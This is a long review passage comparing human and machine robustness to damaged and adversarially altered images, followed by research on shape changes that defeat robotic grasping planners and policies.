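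### Geometric masks and six people

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested one of their image changes on people. They laid a semi-transparent grid of coloured hexagons over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories and asked six people to name the category, with no time limit. This test used 25 photographs at each opacity level tested, on a scale from 0 to 255. The models chose among the same ten categories but saw many more photographs.

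| | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on a similar mask | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| CLIP-ViT-B-16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

In the paper's own figures, three models did better than people at mask opacity 64, and the retrained ResNet-50 did better at 96. These leads are tiny, since one answer from one person moves the human average by two thirds of a point, but the figures still don't support the paper's conclusion that people beat all the models at every strength of mask.

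At opacity 128, people were clearly better than the ordinary ResNet-50. Their lead of six or seven points over the two best models is much less certain, because it is based on only 150 human answers. The mask also favoured people, because the researchers picked one that caused some of the highest failure rates in models. A mask chosen to confuse people might have given a different ranking.

The comparison with people also left out the strongest model, DINOv2-G. On the full set of 1,000 categories, the same mask at opacity 128 cut DINOv2-B's correct answers by 60.2% but DINOv2-G's by only 18.3%. Since DINOv2-B came within seven points of people on the ten-category test, DINOv2-G might well have matched them had it been tested.

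A classifier that scores well on one kind of change may still fail on another. After retraining with triangular masks, the ResNet-50 also performed well with hexagons, other polygons and masks at twice the opacity, but its failure rate rose again when the researchers changed the mask's colours.

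## Experiments that put people and image classifiers to the same test

The comparison through a grid of coloured hexagons involved only six people. Since 2018, vision researchers have run much larger comparisons using noise, blur, sketches and misleading textures. Others have tested whether small changes found by search, which mislead classifiers, can also mislead people.

### Damaged pictures at a glance

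In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave people and three ImageNet networks the same pictures, damaged in twelve ways. A person saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds to cut short further processing of the picture, and then clicked one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or knife. To get a comparable answer from a network, the researchers added up its scores for the ImageNet categories within each of the 16.

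Most of the twelve experiments had only five or six participants, but together the experiments collected 82,880 answers. Vision laboratories often test a few people many times, which measures each person precisely but gives little idea of how much people in general differ.

People and networks did about equally well on pictures with the colour removed or altered. People did slightly better when the contrast was low, and much better on pictures with random noise, blur, rotation or local scrambling. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle", while people spread their guesses fairly evenly over the categories.

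Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on damaged pictures. A network trained on one kind of damage beat people on that kind, but usually gained little on the others. One network learned to cope with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount, although the two look much alike to a person. So by 2018 a developer could beat human vision on any damage that was easy to simulate in advance, but people were still better at coping with damage they had not prepared for.

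### Shape or texture

Nearly everyone would call a cat with the skin of an elephant a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures of this sort, each combining the shape of one object with the surface of another. They used only shapes and textures that all four of their networks could identify separately, so an inability to recognise cats can't explain why a network didn't answer "cat". They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The whole study collected 48,560 answers from 97 people across nine experiments.

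Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that textures such as fur or metal no longer identified the object, and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. It chose the shape 81% of the time. It also coped better than the ordinary network with almost every kind of damage except blur, although its training had included none of them. Its accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, but a network trained on both sets of pictures and then briefly on the originals reached 76.7%.

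A later experiment suggests that attending to shape does not by itself make a classifier robust. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared five versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Versions with more of this training chose the shape more often, but average accuracy on damaged pictures was 54.5% with none and 50.1% with the most. Repainting the pictures also made the training set more varied, which may have helped more than the attention to shape did.

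### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

Two observers can each be right 80% of the time and still see very differently, if they fail on different pictures. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use error consistency, written κ:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, and p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. c_exp is the share on which they would match by chance if their errors were independent. For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they match on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

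On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and the much older AlexNet. Networks resembled one another far more closely than people did, even when their designs differed.

The 2021 study extended the comparison to 52 models and 90 people on 17 collections of altered pictures, and recorded 85,120 human answers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the collections.

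| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, second ordinary copy | 1 million | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50, most adversarial training | 1 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, larger training set | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
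| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The models in the first two rows have the same design and were trained on the same photographs, but their error consistency differs by 0.03, so a gap of that size between other models is weak evidence of a real difference. CLIP's lead and the gain from adversarial training are both larger than that. Adversarial training made the errors more like people's but also slightly more frequent.

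ViT-L and Noisy Student beat the human average, Noisy Student by a wide margin. The best models did better than people on twelve of the 17 collections. People did better on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting textures. On these five, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, but on the twelve where models led, they did not. Noisy Student is the clearest example of this mismatch, with the highest accuracy of all 52 models but one of the lower scores for error consistency.

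Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more than 200 milliseconds to look at each picture. *LAION-C* (2025) largely addresses this limitation. Nineteen students looked at each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, chose among 16 categories and earned a bonus for good scores. The best models still matched or beat the best students. So by 2025, people no longer coped better than the strongest models with noise and distortion, at least for pictures of common objects and a short list of answers.

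### Errors sorted by difficulty

An average over 17 collections mixes pictures that almost anyone can name with pictures that nobody can. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went back to the 2021 answers and sorted the kinds and levels of damage by how hard people had found them. Their score for each level is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

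where the two averages are people's accuracy on damaged and undamaged pictures, converted to a scale that suits percentages, and s is the spread of accuracy on the undamaged ones. A score of −3 means that accuracy has fallen by three times the normal spread. This puts blur and noise on one scale, which their own settings cannot do.

In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than chance, so their errors had no pattern to compare with the models' errors. In the other 54, models that learn from pictures and text together, such as CLIP, made the most human-like errors overall. Older convolutional networks such as ResNet made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design, when the images were moderately damaged, but vision transformers' errors were more human-like when the damage was severe. No model resembled people as closely as people resembled one another.

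Xu and colleagues also counted how often two observers give the same wrong answer, which κ ignores. At moderate damage, several models came close to the human level on this measure, so some pictures lead people and networks to the same wrong answer. The human baseline comes from only four participants per condition.

The newest general-purpose models may be closer still to people, though the evidence comes from a different task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares models with ten people on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate marks as belonging together. The average κ between two people was 0.489, while the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59 against the average of all ten people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a group average is easier to match than one person's erratic answers. The most typical person scored 0.616 against the same group, higher than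 any of the models. Accuracy was again a poor guide to how closely a model matched people. SigLIP, a model that learns from pictures and captions, was more accurate than people, but its correct answers matched the items people found easy much less closely than Claude Opus 4.6's did (a correlation of 0.53 against 0.81).

### Altered pictures that sway people

None of these experiments involved a search for changes that cause errors. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested such changes on 38 people. They could not attack a brain directly, so they searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once, in the hope that these would transfer to people. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the edges of the picture, as the human eye does.

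Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes to the pictures were as large as 32 brightness steps out of 255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit of 4. They were visible, but the researchers judged that anyone with enough time would still recognise the original object.

Visible noise makes any picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the pattern itself misled people. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but stops it lining up with the object. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. In another condition, neither of the two choices was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane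 altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the category favoured by the change more often than chance. The effect on people was modest, and far weaker than the effect such changes have on a network.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a machine's answer instead of giving their own. Their first experiment used 48 pictures that look like abstract patterns but that a network labels confidently. Two hundred people chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other pictures, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that many of the patterns somewhat resemble their labels, as black and yellow stripes suit "school bus" better than "penguin". People could pick the network's label without believing that the stripes were a bus, so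 the result doesn't show that they make the network's mistake.

Much fainter changes can influence people's choices if the test is sensitive enough. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. If the photograph showed a vase, for example, one copy might be altered to push a classifier towards "cat", and people were asked which copy looked more like a cat. They picked that copy more than half the time, even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The bias was small, but asking people to choose between two vases can detect an influence far too weak to make anyone call a vase a cat.

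Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, found a much stronger effect when they computed the changes on adversarially trained networks. They limited the overall length of the change instead of capping each brightness value. Changes computed on ordinary networks hardly affected the categories that people reported, but changes of the same length computed on adversarially trained networks disrupted people's answers severely, nearly as much as they disrupted the networks', and could steer those answers towards a category chosen in advance. People had seemed stable under changes of this length only because earlier attacks had used networks that were poor models of human vision.

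These people may not have made a mistake. If a small change makes a picture look like a dog, "dog" may be the right word for the new picture, just as "cube" arguably was for the altered football. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people give to the unaltered picture. They point out that a stricter rule requiring the change to be invisible would make it impossible by definition to fool a person.

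People can also fail abruptly without any attack. In 2016, Ullman, Assif and colleagues cropped photographs little by little until most people could no longer name the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) quotes their result that going from the last recognisable crop to a slightly smaller one cut recognition by 71 points for people and 14 for the machines. But the researchers had selected those crops based on where people failed. *Five Points to Check* also describes the same test with crops selected using a network instead, and there the network had the larger drop. The test tends to make whichever one was used to select the crops look more brittle.

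### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a search to set adversarially trained classifiers against each other and let people decide between them. They took two classifiers f and g and two categories, A and B, and looked for a picture x that minimises

$$-\log f(A\mid x) - \log g(B\mid x)$$

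The sum is small only when f is confident of A and g is confident of B. The search adjusted the inputs to a program that generates pictures, rather than the pixels themselves, so the results still looked like objects of some sort. Four classifiers make six pairs, and eight categories allow 56 ordered choices of A and B. Three pictures for each combination made 1,008 pictures in total.

Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, and ten different people judged each picture. They chose between the two categories and reported how sure they were. The four classifiers agreed with people on 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the pictures designed around each classifier. A person's answer matched the vote of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

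The figures near 50% are less damning than they look, because the experiment's design guarantees their average. The two classifiers in a pair always give different answers, and the person must choose one of those two, so every human answer agrees with exactly one classifier. If people agreed with f on 87% of the pictures, they would agree with g on 13%, and the average would still be 50%. The same would be true of two excellent classifiers that disagreed with each other on one picture in a million. Agreement also stayed near 50% on pictures about which people were unanimous or certain, but this adds little for the same reason.

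The design could have shown one classifier to be closer to human judgement than the others. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues replaced the human answers with ones drawn from a single classifier's preferences, and that classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With people's actual answers, no classifier came close to that score. Within each pair, people's answers split no more unevenly than 42% to 58%, and no split differed significantly from even. So none of the four classifiers is clearly closer to human judgement than the others, although their robust accuracies range from 42% to 62%.

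The comparison with 17 other adversarially trained classifiers is more useful because they were not used to make the pictures, so the way the pictures were made did not limit how often they could agree with people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 73.2% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, 14 points more than the classifiers' average (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). A classifier's robust accuracy did not predict how well it agreed with people.

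I think that gap is real but inflated, for the same reason as the gap in the cropping experiments. The researchers chose these pictures because adversarially trained classifiers disagree about them, and the 17 others are classifiers of the same general kind. Two of the 17 agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. The researchers did not select pictures for disagreement among people. If they had chosen pictures that two particular people disagreed about, those two would necessarily have averaged 50%, and agreement among everyone else might well have been lower.

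The result is evidence against the hope that adversarial training would give a network human category boundaries as well as robustness. Such training constrains a network's answers only for images very close to real photographs. The generated pictures are well outside that range, yet people could still sort most of them consistently. This is compatible with the success of Gaziv and colleagues, because a network can share enough with human vision to find changes that sway people and still place many category boundaries differently from people.

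### Pictures that only the network can name

A classifier can also be too stable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by searching for a very large change to an image that leaves the classifier's correct answer unchanged. In CIFAR-10 pictures altered this way, the objects turn into coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 still gives the original label with almost complete confidence.

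Borji showed some of the altered pictures to people in a pilot with five participants. At the largest change, about nine times as long as a full attack at the usual budget of 8/255, people named the object correctly in one of twelve answers (8%), compared with 85% on unaltered pictures. Most of them answered "cannot tell". They did about as badly on random noise of the same length. The pilot is large enough to show that the pictures are very hard for people to recognize, but too small to show how recognition falls as the change grows.

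The classifier scored 100% because the search kept only pictures that it still labelled correctly, so the score does not show that it sees better than people. A second network, which was not used in the search, labelled 48.5% of these pictures correctly. The experiment does show that a network can be certain about pictures that contain almost nothing a person could use. This fits the geometric theory's claim that networks label far more pictures as "cat" than people do, and the experiment did include a few people. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to keep on its original answer, so adversarial training gave no protection.

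### What could make human vision robust

Researchers usually attribute the difference between people and classifiers to some mix of four factors: people have time to think again, they move their eyes, they see sharply only in the middle of their view, and they have seen an enormous variety of scenes.

#### Time and feedback

The brain's visual areas have many more feedback connections than forward ones, so a first impression can be checked against the image. Most image classifiers lack this feedback. People outperformed the networks of 2018 even when they saw an image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt feedback. Long deliberation therefore cannot explain their lead, but feedback might, because some of it probably survives the interruption.

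The designers of CORnet-S modelled it on the primate visual system and gave it internal feedback loops, but on the pictures with conflicting textures its errors matched people's no better than those of ResNet-50, which has no loops. Error consistency with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.068 for ResNet-50. Between the two networks it was much higher, at 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence against that one design and leave open whether other kinds of feedback would help with difficult pictures.

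For changes found by search, viewing time seems to matter more. Elsayed and colleagues needed very short exposures to produce errors, and their altered pictures were easy to recognise without a time limit. But extra time does not fully protect people, because the faint changes used by Veerabadran and colleagues biased people who could look for as long as they wanted. To measure the effect of viewing time, an experiment would have to show the same altered pictures to comparable people for different lengths of time, using changes computed on adversarially trained networks.

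#### Eye movements and the fovea

Eye movements give the brain several slightly different views of a scene, and a change tuned to one view may fail in the next. But a 200-millisecond glimpse allows only one fixation, so eye movements played almost no part in people's advantage over classifiers on noisy and blurred images. They may matter more against changes found by searching for ones that cause errors, although attackers averaged over random shifts of the picture to beat defences that relied on them.

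The fovea, the small central region of the eye, sees fine detail. Vision outside it is blurred, so a fine pattern near the edge of a picture has no effect on a person looking at the middle. Elsayed and colleagues built that blur into all ten of their networks and could still find changes that made the networks misclassify images, because the search found changes that survive the blur. A fixed blur therefore blocks some attacks but does not remove the weakness. They did not test a sharp region that moves around the picture, as a person's does.

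#### Varied visual experience

People have not seen most of the artificial distortions used in the 2018 experiments, so they cannot have learned to handle each one separately, which was the only way the networks of that time could. What people learn from seeing objects in ordinary conditions, such as through rain, in bad light or half hidden behind other things, must carry over to new kinds of distortion.

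Networks trained on more varied pictures have moved in the same direction. In the 2021 study, the size of the training set affected accuracy more than the training objective or the network's design did. In the clearest comparison, which kept the design fixed, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.7% when its training set grew from one million pictures to 940 million. Training data also affect which errors a network makes. On sketches, the error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a quite different design trained on the same photographs, was 0.74. It was 0.44 between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on photographs and the other on the repainted versions.

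A large training set is not enough by itself, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on altered pictures despite its 400 million training examples. Only the combination of that much data with a vision transformer did well. Web collections may also contain some of the test's alterations, such as greyscale pictures, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those alterations rather than a general skill.

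Of the four explanations, varied experience has the best experimental support for ordinary image damage. It explains much less about changes found by searching for whatever fools a model. Small changes of this kind still fool multimodal models trained on huge datasets, and people have presumably never practised on them.

### Attacking a brain without its gradient

Any claim that people resist adversarial examples faces a serious objection. An attacker who can read all of a network's weights can compute exactly how to change each pixel to mislead it. Because nobody can do this for a brain, experiments on people use changes designed for other targets, and these can make a vulnerable system look safe.

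The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues looked almost immune to image changes designed to fool an ordinary network, but it mislabeled more than half the pictures in a direct attack, where the changes were designed to fool this particular network. People seem similarly resistant to changes designed for ordinary networks, and they too become more vulnerable when the changes are designed for a network that resembles them more. Nobody knows how far a direct attack would lower a person's accuracy.

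Attacks that need no gradient are also impractical to run on people. The search in the 2026 experiment with the four classifiers tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 candidates for one picture. At three seconds each, a person would need about nine hours to view them all, and would work out what the picture was meant to show long before the end. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual people may have their own weak points of this kind, which experiments cannot easily find.

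A more promising approach is to build a model of the brain and attack the model. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes such work using scans of people's brains as they viewed photographs, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Most of the image changes were too faint for people to notice. Models built on adversarially trained networks gave more brain-like results than models built on standard networks. The work has so far tested only the models, and how the living brain responds to such patterns is still unknown.

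In 2022, in work that Reznik and colleagues cite, Guo, Lee and colleagues aimed attacks at activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. They found that the neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of adversarially trained networks. Disturbing a neuron doesn't necessarily cause a wrong decision, because the rest of the brain may correct for it. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that biological vision is stable because individual neurons are immune to such attacks.

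The objection doesn't remove all of the human advantage. Ordinary networks also fail on images altered to fool other systems, and that is a fair comparison with people. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B mislabelled most of the photographs altered in this way, and no experiment using changes from ordinary networks has moved people's considered answers that far. People are therefore very probably more robust than ordinary classifiers to small changes found by search. Whether they are more robust than the best adversarially trained classifiers is an open question, and the experiments of Gaziv and of Guo give some reason to doubt it.

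## Grasping trials with objects whose shape has been slightly altered

A robot may drop an altered object because its software chose a bad grasp or because the new shape allows no secure grasp. Even a small change in shape can affect the mechanics of a two-finger grasp.

### Friction cones

When a finger presses on a surface, part of its force acts at right angles to the surface, along a line called the contact normal, and the rest acts along the surface. Friction stops the finger from sliding as long as

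$$f_t \le \mu f_n$$

where fₙ is the force along the normal, fₜ is the force along the surface, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is higher for rubber than for polished metal. The forces that satisfy this rule form a cone around the contact normal. WPI's *Grasping*, a set of lecture slides, defines this friction cone as the forces that a hand can apply at a contact without sliding on the object. The cone's half-angle, measured from its centre line to its edge, is arctan μ.

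The two fingers of a parallel-jaw gripper push towards each other along the grasp axis, the line between their contact points. The grasp can hold only if this axis lies inside the friction cone at both contacts, a requirement called the antipodal condition.

Suppose each finger pushes with 20 newtons (N) on a block whose two gripped faces slope, so that each contact normal is 15 degrees from the grasp axis. Then 19.3 N acts into each face and 5.2 N acts along it. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction can oppose up to 9.7 N, so the grasp holds. At 0.2 it can oppose only 3.9 N, so the block slips out. The grasp holds only if the 15-degree tilt is within the friction cone, whose half-angle is 26.6 degrees at a coefficient of 0.5 and 11.3 degrees at 0.2. Squeezing harder doesn't help, because the forces into and along each face grow in the same proportion.

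The object's weight also uses up friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same 20 N squeeze can hold about 2.0 kg when the faces are parallel. If the faces slope sideways, it can hold about 1.7 kg at a tilt of 15 degrees, 0.7 kg at 25 degrees and nothing beyond 26.6 degrees. A few more degrees of tilt therefore make little difference when the faces are nearly parallel, but may determine whether the grasp holds when the tilt is already close to the limit.

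If the object's centre of mass isn't on the grasp axis, gravity also twists the object around that axis. A hard, pointed fingertip can barely resist this, but a soft one flattens into a patch that resists both twisting and sliding. The soft contact model taught in UC Berkeley's robotics course includes this friction against twisting, up to a limit proportional to how hard the finger presses.

### Scoring a grasp before trying it

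A robot has only rough estimates of where the object and its own fingers are, and the friction between them is unknown. Mahler, Pokorny and colleagues (2016), in *Dex-Net 1.0*, therefore scored each grasp by its probability of force closure under uncertainty in all three. A grasp has force closure if the contacts can resist a push or twist in any direction. For two soft fingers, this is equivalent to the antipodal condition.

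The friction values in the later Dex-Net 2.0 illustrate this measure. Mahler and colleagues drew the friction coefficient at random, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If friction were the only uncertainty, a grasp with both faces tilted 15 degrees would hold in about 99% of draws, because it needs a coefficient of only 0.27. At 30 degrees, it needs a coefficient of 0.58 and would hold in about 22% of draws.

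Mahler and colleagues also tested their planner on eight printed objects with awkward features, such as smooth curves and narrow openings. People chose these shapes to be difficult, without searching for the planner's weak points. A grasp counted as a success if the gripper still held the object after lifting, moving and shaking it. The comparison method recognised the object, estimated its position and looked up a stored grasp.

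| Method | Eight awkward objects, known in advance (80 trials) | Ten new household objects (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored grasp | 95% | 52% |
| Dex-Net 2.0 network | 93% | 80% |

The look-up method was excellent on known shapes but failed on almost half its attempts with new ones, because it had to use a grasp computed for a different object. The network's performance dropped less, but the two figures in its row come from different versions, and the version tested on the awkward objects had extra training on them.

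*Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018), which used the same eight objects, describes many of their surfaces as "difficult or impossible to grasp". But only about six of the 80 trials failed, with ten trials on each object, so every object must have had at least one workable grasp. A trained planner can therefore succeed in most trials even when an object has many surfaces that are hard to grasp.

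### Removing the opposing faces

*Adversarial Grasp Objects*, by Wang and colleagues, presents three algorithms meant to remove an object's workable grasps. Two of them find pairs of faces that form antipodal grasps and move the corners of those faces, within limits that keep the shape similar. One moves the corners at random and the other systematically. The third combines a generative adversarial network (GAN), a program that learns to produce new examples resembling a collection, with a search that repeatedly favours the shapes with the worst grasp scores.

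The table gives the reduction in graspability, calculated with the Dex-Net 1.0 measure. The bottles come from ShapeNet, a public collection of digital models.

| Starting shape | Random moves | Systematic moves | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting cylinders | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| Intersecting prisms | 12% | 11% | 36% |
| Bottles | 32% | 21% | 17% |

These reductions are moderate, and no algorithm was best on every shape. Wang and colleagues also printed some of the objects and report that physical experiments confirmed the effect for all three algorithms.

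Evan Ackerman described preliminary trials with altered objects in an IEEE Spectrum article, which Low (2019) reposted as *Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp*. One object was a cube with shallow pyramids on three of its six faces, so that no two faces were directly opposite and parallel. The shallowest pyramid had a slope of 10 degrees. Dex-Net software predicted that its chosen grasps would succeed 100% of the time, but a real gripper succeeded 13% of the time on the altered cubes and altered cuboctahedrons (14-faced solids). The article doesn't give the number of trials.

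The article suggests that a 3D camera could miss such a shallow slope, so a planner would treat the object as an ordinary cube. That can't easily explain the whole gap, because the prediction came from running the software on the altered object in simulation. A finger pressing on a 10-degree slope, with a flat face opposite, needs a friction coefficient of only 0.18, so the friction-cone rule also predicts success on the shallowest pyramid. More likely, real friction was lower than assumed, or the cube twisted. The gripper had point-like fingertips, which offer little resistance to twisting, whereas the robot that reached 93% on the eight awkward objects had silicone tips.

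The software was too confident, but it is unclear whether it also chose the wrong grasps, because better ones may not have existed. The researchers tried pinching the objects with two fingers, wearing thimbles to imitate a robot's hard fingertips, and found the objects hard to pick up. This informal test is some evidence that the shapes are difficult for any two hard fingers to grasp.

### Deforming an object around one grasp

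*AdvGrasp* is by a different team, whose first author is also named Wang. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that trying to make an object hard to grasp from every angle often produces conspicuous and unrealistic shapes. They instead keep one working grasp fixed and deform the object around it.

Their program lowers two quantities. The first is lift capability, the weight the grasp supports divided by the finger force needed to support it. A deformation that moves the centre of mass away from the fingers increases the torque (twisting force) from gravity, so the fingers must press harder. The second is the stability margin. The fingers can produce a certain range of forces and twists at their contacts, and the margin is the distance from zero to the nearest edge of that range. A small margin means that a weak disturbance in the worst direction can break the hold. The program minimises

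$$LC + \lambda_1\, GS + \lambda_2\, \text{Lap}$$

where LC is the lift capability, GS is the stability margin, Lap is a penalty for rough surfaces, and the λs set the balance. It surrounds the object with a box of control points, shifts the points by trial and error so that the object bends with them, and repeats the process with a finer grid, for five rounds in all.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues tested 20 objects, using only grasps that had lifted the original. On average, after the attack, the smallest two-finger force that could hold 1 kg rose from 19.8 N to 26.1 N, and the largest disturbance that the grasp withstood fell from 32.8 N to 21.6 N. The effect varied widely between objects. The force needed for a strawberry rose from 8.3 N, almost the minimum that friction allows, to 33.2 N, but six objects needed less force than before, including a toy aeroplane that needed only half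 as much.

They also printed two of the objects, a Dabao SOD bottle and a soup can, and used lead balls to bring each to 1 kg. With the force capped at 30 N for the bottle and 20 N for the can, the gripper lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions. This agrees with the simulation, in which the original bottle needed 27.9 N and the altered one 32.8 N, while the original can needed 16.2 N and the altered one 32.0 N. With a slightly higher cap, the gripper might have held the altered bottle. The paper gives no trial counts for this test.

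The result shows that a stored grasp can stop working after a modest change in shape, which would matter for a factory robot that repeats one programmed movement. It isn't evidence that a grasp planner would fail, because the trials did not allow software to inspect the altered object and choose a new grasp.

In a separate comparison, PointNetGPD, a network that rates grasps, failed to classify many of the altered grasps as bad, although most of them were bad in physical simulation. The researchers attribute this to the network's reliance on the shape near the fingers, which contains little information about where the centre of mass is.

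An attack can also target the software alone. According to Wang and colleagues, Alharthi and Brandão (2024) lowered a network's rating of a grasp by changing one pixel or placing a barely visible ball in the scene. These changes did not necessarily make the grasp itself less secure.

### Searching with the robot's policy in the loop

*Geometric Red-Teaming* puts the policy back into the test. Goel and colleagues treat it as a sealed box that they can run but not inspect, and search for shapes on which it fails:

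1. Choose a few handle points on a digital model of the object, which the search may move, and anchor points, which must stay still. A vision-language model suggests the handles from four views of the object, or a person picks them.
2. Generate a group of altered shapes by moving the handles at random. A deformation program bends the surface smoothly between the handles and the anchors.
3. Run the unchanged policy on every shape in a physics simulator, from many starting positions.
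4. Keep the shapes with the lowest success rates, copy them, move a random subset of their handles and test again.

Changing only some handles at a time lets the search refine a damaging shape without losing the features that made it damaging. Simulators don't supply the gradients that image attacks use, so the search relies on success rates alone.

The grasping test used Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from a 3D scan, on 22 household objects. Each object got 64 simulated grasp attempts. The network had to succeed on at least 25% of attempts with the original shape for the object to be included, so some of the starting scores may have been poor. The main result is the largest relative drop found for each object, averaged over the set:

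$$\Delta = \max_{\theta}\frac{S_0 - S_\theta}{S_0}$$

Deforming an object's shape reduced the grasping success rate by an average of 76.3% relative to the rate on the original object. A drop of that size would take a policy from 80% success to about 19%.

A second version of the search limits the average distance that the handles move. If a proposed shape exceeds the limit, the program scales all the movements by the same factor to bring the average down to it. With this limit, the drop was still 58.3%, and the altered surfaces were barely more complex than the originals.

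The same method also worked for opening a drawer and pushing a plug into a socket. The plug task had two policies, one that works from positions and one that also starts with a 3D scan.

| Task | Handles chosen by the model | Handles chosen by a person | Person's handles, small deformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, positions only | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
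| Inserting a plug, with 3D scan | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

#### How much the search contributes

Goel and colleagues repeated the grasping test with random deformations that did not build on earlier failures. The worst of these shapes lowered success by 63.3% with randomly chosen handles and by 65.1% with the model's handles. With the same choice of handles, the optimised search added only about 11 points to the drop. Random noise, by contrast, does almost no harm to image classifiers, and damaging changes have to be found by a precise search. Shapes that defeat a grasping policy therefore seem to be much easier to find than images that defeat a classifier.

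But even the random figures describe the worst shape out of many, and the average effect of a random deformation could be much smaller. Taking the worst result also exaggerates the drop, because luck affects every score. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and it makes 64 attempts on each of 200 shapes. The lowest of the 200 scores would typically be about 33%, which looks like a relative drop of a third even though all the shapes are equally hard. A search that evaluates hundreds of shapes will have some of this bias unless the researchers test the chosen shape again with fresh attempts.

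#### Trials on real arms

The real-robot trials were new attempts of this kind. Goel and colleagues printed two altered plugs, one altered mustard bottle and one altered screwdriver. The original bottle and screwdriver were printed in the same plastic, so a difference in material can't explain the results for those two objects.

| Object | Trials per shape | Original shape | Altered shape | Altered shape after retraining |
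|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first alteration | 40 | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second alteration | 40 | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% | not run |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% | not run |

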